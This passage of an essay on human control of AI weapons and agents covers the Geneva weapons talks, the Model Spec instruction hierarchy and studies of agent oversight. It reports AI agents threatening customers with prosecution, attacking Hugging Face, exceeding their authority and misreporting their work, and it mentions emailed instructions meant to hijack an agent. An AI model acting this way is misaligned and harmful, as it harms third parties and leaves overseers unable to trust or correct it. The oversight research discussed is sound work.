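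She causes every strike, and each time she intends to destroy a launcher. To test whether she controls the strikes, we need to examine one that should not happen. Suppose one of the vehicles is a lorry carrying water pipes, with a family sheltering behind it. The software learned to treat long tubes on a lorry as a sign of a launcher, much as the other program learned to treat snow as a sign of a wolf, and it doesn't detect people. The soldier would never knowingly kill a family, but the picture doesn't show them, and ten seconds is too short to ask for a better one. The missile launches whether or not the family is there, so the system as a whole, including her, does not track her reason for sparing them.

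Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow an example of even emptier approval from the defence researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre: "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The soldier has more control than that, because she would probably reject a picture of an ambulance with a red cross on its roof. But she would respond to some reasons for rejecting a picture and not others, and a log of 200 approvals doesn't record which.

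Tracing fails too, because no single person has both an understanding of the system and a sense of responsibility for its use. The soldier knows that others will hold her responsible, since her name is in the log. But she thinks the score means that 91 out of 100 such vehicles are launchers, when the true figure is much lower in a district full of building sites. The programmers know this and assume that she will catch the mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case, in which the commanders feel responsible for a weapon but overestimate it, and the programmers who understand its limits don't feel responsible for its use. If the family dies, the soldier is likely to become a moral crumple zone.

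More time would help her only if she had something better to look at. Confining the system to a stretch of desert where nobody drives lorries full of pipes might help more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that when automated cars can't deal safely with cyclists, giving the cars their own lanes improves human control over them. Human control can therefore increase even as people approve fewer actions. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, but they also doubt that existing military procedures would be enough, because commanders may not understand the systems they deploy.

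### Is the standard usable, and is it fair?

One difficulty is measuring human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that somebody has to decide how reliable a system must be, and that people with different moral views may disagree about which reasons are relevant. Two inspectors could therefore examine the same weapon and reach opposite verdicts without either getting a fact wrong. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also found an ambiguity in current accounts and tried to make the idea easier for designers to apply.

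This is a serious problem for anyone writing a treaty, but it matters less when comparing one arrangement with another. An army could slip false proposals, such as lorries, ambulances and empty sheds, into the soldier's training sessions and count how many she rejects. If she approves 45 out of 50, her approval is worth very little on any theory. The test would somewhat overstate how carefully she usually looks, because people look harder when they know someone is checking.

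A second difficulty is that tracking requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose they must be. Suppose engineers program the system never to propose a target within 300 metres of a hospital. It then tracks a good reason, and would do so even if the soldier were asleep. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and allow the relevant reasons to come from designers, legislators or policy-makers. On their account, then, humans can control the weapon even when the soldier at the screen controls nothing.

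*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) reports a deeper version of this worry, also from Veluwenkamp. He argues that a system should track the reasons that count for or against an act, rather than whatever moves the person in charge. But the reason not to bomb a hospital may count for everyone, so although a weapon that responds to it is behaving well, we can't tell from this who controls it. Tracing helps because it requires identifying a particular person, but that person may be an engineer who left the company years ago.

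Critics can also object that commanders have never met such a standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can obey the law where it would be used, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether the general's staff could switch it off in time. No general could answer comparable questions about each of a hundred nineteen-year-old recruits.

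But a recruit who shoots a prisoner is the author of that act and can answer for it, so the general doesn't need to understand him completely. If a machine cannot answer for what it does, somebody else has to understand it better than a general understands a recruit. Artillery is a better precedent for the critics, since gunners fire over hills at people they can't see, and a shell doesn't respond to a white flag. Still, a shell lands soon after firing, near a place the gunner chose, while a weapon that searches a valley for three hours determines both when and where it strikes.

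### What governments agreed in Geneva

Diplomats have been working on limits of this kind under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. A group of government experts spent three years on a draft and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The draft doesn't rely solely on a phrase such as "meaningful human control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the view of the advocacy group Article 36 that such phrases are an "overarching shorthand" and that more specific rules must give them substance.

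In its statement to the experts, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the campaign group listed what the draft's paragraph on human control would require:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can judge whether the use of the weapon is lawful and ethical;
- limits on matters such as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
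- an assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon.

Like the stretch of desert, the limits on area and duration keep the weapon away from situations it can't handle. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE LAWS *Rolling Text* (2025), also called for realistic testing and training so that commanders and operators understand what a weapon can and cannot do. That is close to the first half of the tracing condition.

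The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but found important gaps in it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The committee finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk killing the wounded or those trying to surrender, as Sparrow's aircraft did. It also wants to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is much more likely than a tank to lose its military role, since it may carry soldiers for a while and then go back to carrying passengers. If a commander sends a weapon after the bus in the morning for a good reason that no longer applies in the afternoon, a weapon that doesn't detect the change is not tracking that reason.

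Governments also disagree about what the words commit them to. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate accepted the text on the understanding that it does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require that either. But the delegate added that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty and that the references to control set no new legal standards, and on that reading a government can accept the text without accepting a new limit.

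Binding rules dominated the review conference in November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the conference decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) gives 2028 as the target date and reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably.

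Governments have therefore agreed to draft rules, but they have not agreed that the rules will be binding. The convention works by consensus, so any one government can still block a binding text. A voluntary text could influence what armies buy and how they train officers, but no court could convict a commander just for ignoring it.

### Whose instructions come first?

While governments argue, companies already decide much of what their AI models will refuse to do. OpenAI does this partly through its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The versions it published in 2025 ranked instructions by who gave them. Rules that only OpenAI could change came first, followed by instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, and then those from the product's users. Below these were defaults, such as tone, that a user could easily change. Text the model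 came across, for example in an email or on a web page, had no authority of its own.

Suppose a bank uses the model to answer customers' questions and tells it to discuss only the bank's mortgages. A customer can get an answer in Polish or in two sentences, but the model should decline if he asks for a comparison with a rival bank. If the bank told the model to help someone build a biological weapon, OpenAI's rules would override the bank's instruction.

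OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision made faithfulness to human intent the foundation and relied more on the model's judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. Under the revision, the model should treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people want, but stay within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

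This resembles Hobbes's account of authority, with one commission inside another. The customer can authorise only what the bank allows, and the bank only what OpenAI allows. When the model refuses the customer, the bank's manager or somebody at OpenAI may well be in control. The arrangement is reasonable if each party knows about the limits above it. But customers usually can't read a bank's instructions to its model, so the man asking about mortgages may not know whether the model can't compare them or the bank has forbidden it to. The ranking also offers some protection against the stranger who emails an agent and asks for its owner's bank details, provided the model treats his email as text, not as an instruction.

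### May a company refuse an army?

Limits set by a company become more controversial when the customer is a government. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to permit any lawful military use of its Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop the company's restrictions on mass surveillance inside the United States and on fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that military decisions belong to the government, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department.

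Defenders of such limits can point out that they take effect before anyone dies, whereas courts usually act afterwards. The company may be the only party that knows how often its model fails. If tracing requires someone who understands the system, it would be odd to ignore a warning from the people who understand it best that it isn't ready. The verdict against Tesla suggests that a manufacturer can also be at fault for setting too few limits.

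The objection is that nobody elected Amodei. Voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons, but they can't remove the head of a company. If a few firms supply the models that armies and ministries depend on, their executives could come to decide what a state may do, a little like Lewis's Conditioners. An executive who forbids surveillance today might later forbid something that a country badly needs for its defence.

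Much depends on what kind of limit the company sets. A firm that won't let its model choose targets isn't choosing targets itself, and the army can look for another supplier. Officials can also read a restriction in a contract and argue with it before they sign. A restriction trained into the model is more troubling if the buyer doesn't know about it, since a commander might discover it in the middle of an operation. A manufacturer is well placed to make an argument like Amodei's about reliability. But a democracy's legislature should decide how much surveillance to allow, and a company's refusal is at best a stopgap until it does.

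### Supervision before the agent starts

Most people who use AI agents have no army or legal department, and they can't watch everything an agent does. Baum and colleagues think these users should do more of their supervising in advance. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies and arranging or declining meetings. If she approved every message, she might as well write them herself. If she looked only at monthly totals, she would notice problems too late.

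Over one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot that was already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students, and she cares a great deal about supervising them. The agent responds well to what Baum and colleagues call *proximal* reasons, which bear on a single action, but it misses a *distal* reason, a broader commitment that matters across many actions. Checking each refusal separately might not reveal the problem, because each one is defensible.

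They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent begins. The agenda would state the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she would inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda. They also use her roles to decide whose reasons the agent should track. She has duties to these students because she is their supervisor, so an agent that responds to those duties is responding to *her* reasons and not just to good reasons in general.

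On their view, she must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That seems fair if answering means explaining what she did and putting things right, but it would be unfair to blame her for something she could not have foreseen. The view also fits the owner whose agent threatened his customers over the weekend, since he wrote its instructions.

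An agenda might not have saved him. He would have had to think of forbidding the agent to mention prosecution, and if he hadn't, customers would have received the threats before he could revise the agenda. Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to foresee every case, so they include conditions under which the agent stops to ask. They also insist that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless something makes the agent follow it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions too. Limits on what an agent can reach, enforced by software outside the agent, are therefore at least as important as good instructions.

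### What people want to approve

Users seem to have fairly clear views about when an agent should ask. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks: finding a payment deadline in a folder, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking which file to submit for a grade. After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

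The students trusted the agent least with the email (3.10 on average), and that was also where they most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65). They did not react the same way to checking the submission, although a mistake there could have harmed them more. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students minded actions they could not undo and that other people would see. Students often tolerated imperfect work but objected when the agent acted without showing them first, even if they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*.

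The students' task was to have the agent draft and send an email, but they apparently hadn't authorised it to send whatever it wrote. Unlike the master in Hobbes's example, whose steward could sign a contract he hadn't seen, they wanted to read the email before the agent sent it. The evidence is limited. Only the email was both irreversible and visible to someone else, so something else about writing to a professor might explain the result. The agent also used a test account.

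Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for complaints and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. They sorted the failures into 23 kinds, including exceeding its authority and misreporting what it had done. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures, and the users thought the more serious ones would be harder to notice. If they are right, a person who plans to step in when something looks wrong is more likely to miss the serious failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who had not, but some of the second group may have had the same failure and missed it.

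Developers could make such failures easier to catch and correct. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public sources about AI agents, mostly research papers, to see which safeguards the sources clearly described.

| What the source clearly described | Sources out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses its tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Points at which someone can stop it | 6 |
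| An independent check of its work | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the damage | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge what it did | 1 |

Companies may have safeguards they don't describe publicly, and Shi and DiFranzo did not choose their sources to be representative. But a record of what an agent did does little to help a customer who has already received a false threat and has nobody to complain to.

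Shi and DiFranzo would put approval checks before actions that are hard to reverse or that affect other people, which is roughly where the students wanted them. They don't recommend asking for approval at every step, because people get tired and start approving out of habit. The firm's owner could let his agent sort the unpaid bills and draft all 4,000 emails, as long as it stopped before sending them. If he then approved the whole batch with one click, he would have no more control than the soldier at her screen. He would do better to read twenty of the drafts, find the one that threatens prosecution, and have the agent rewrite the rest.
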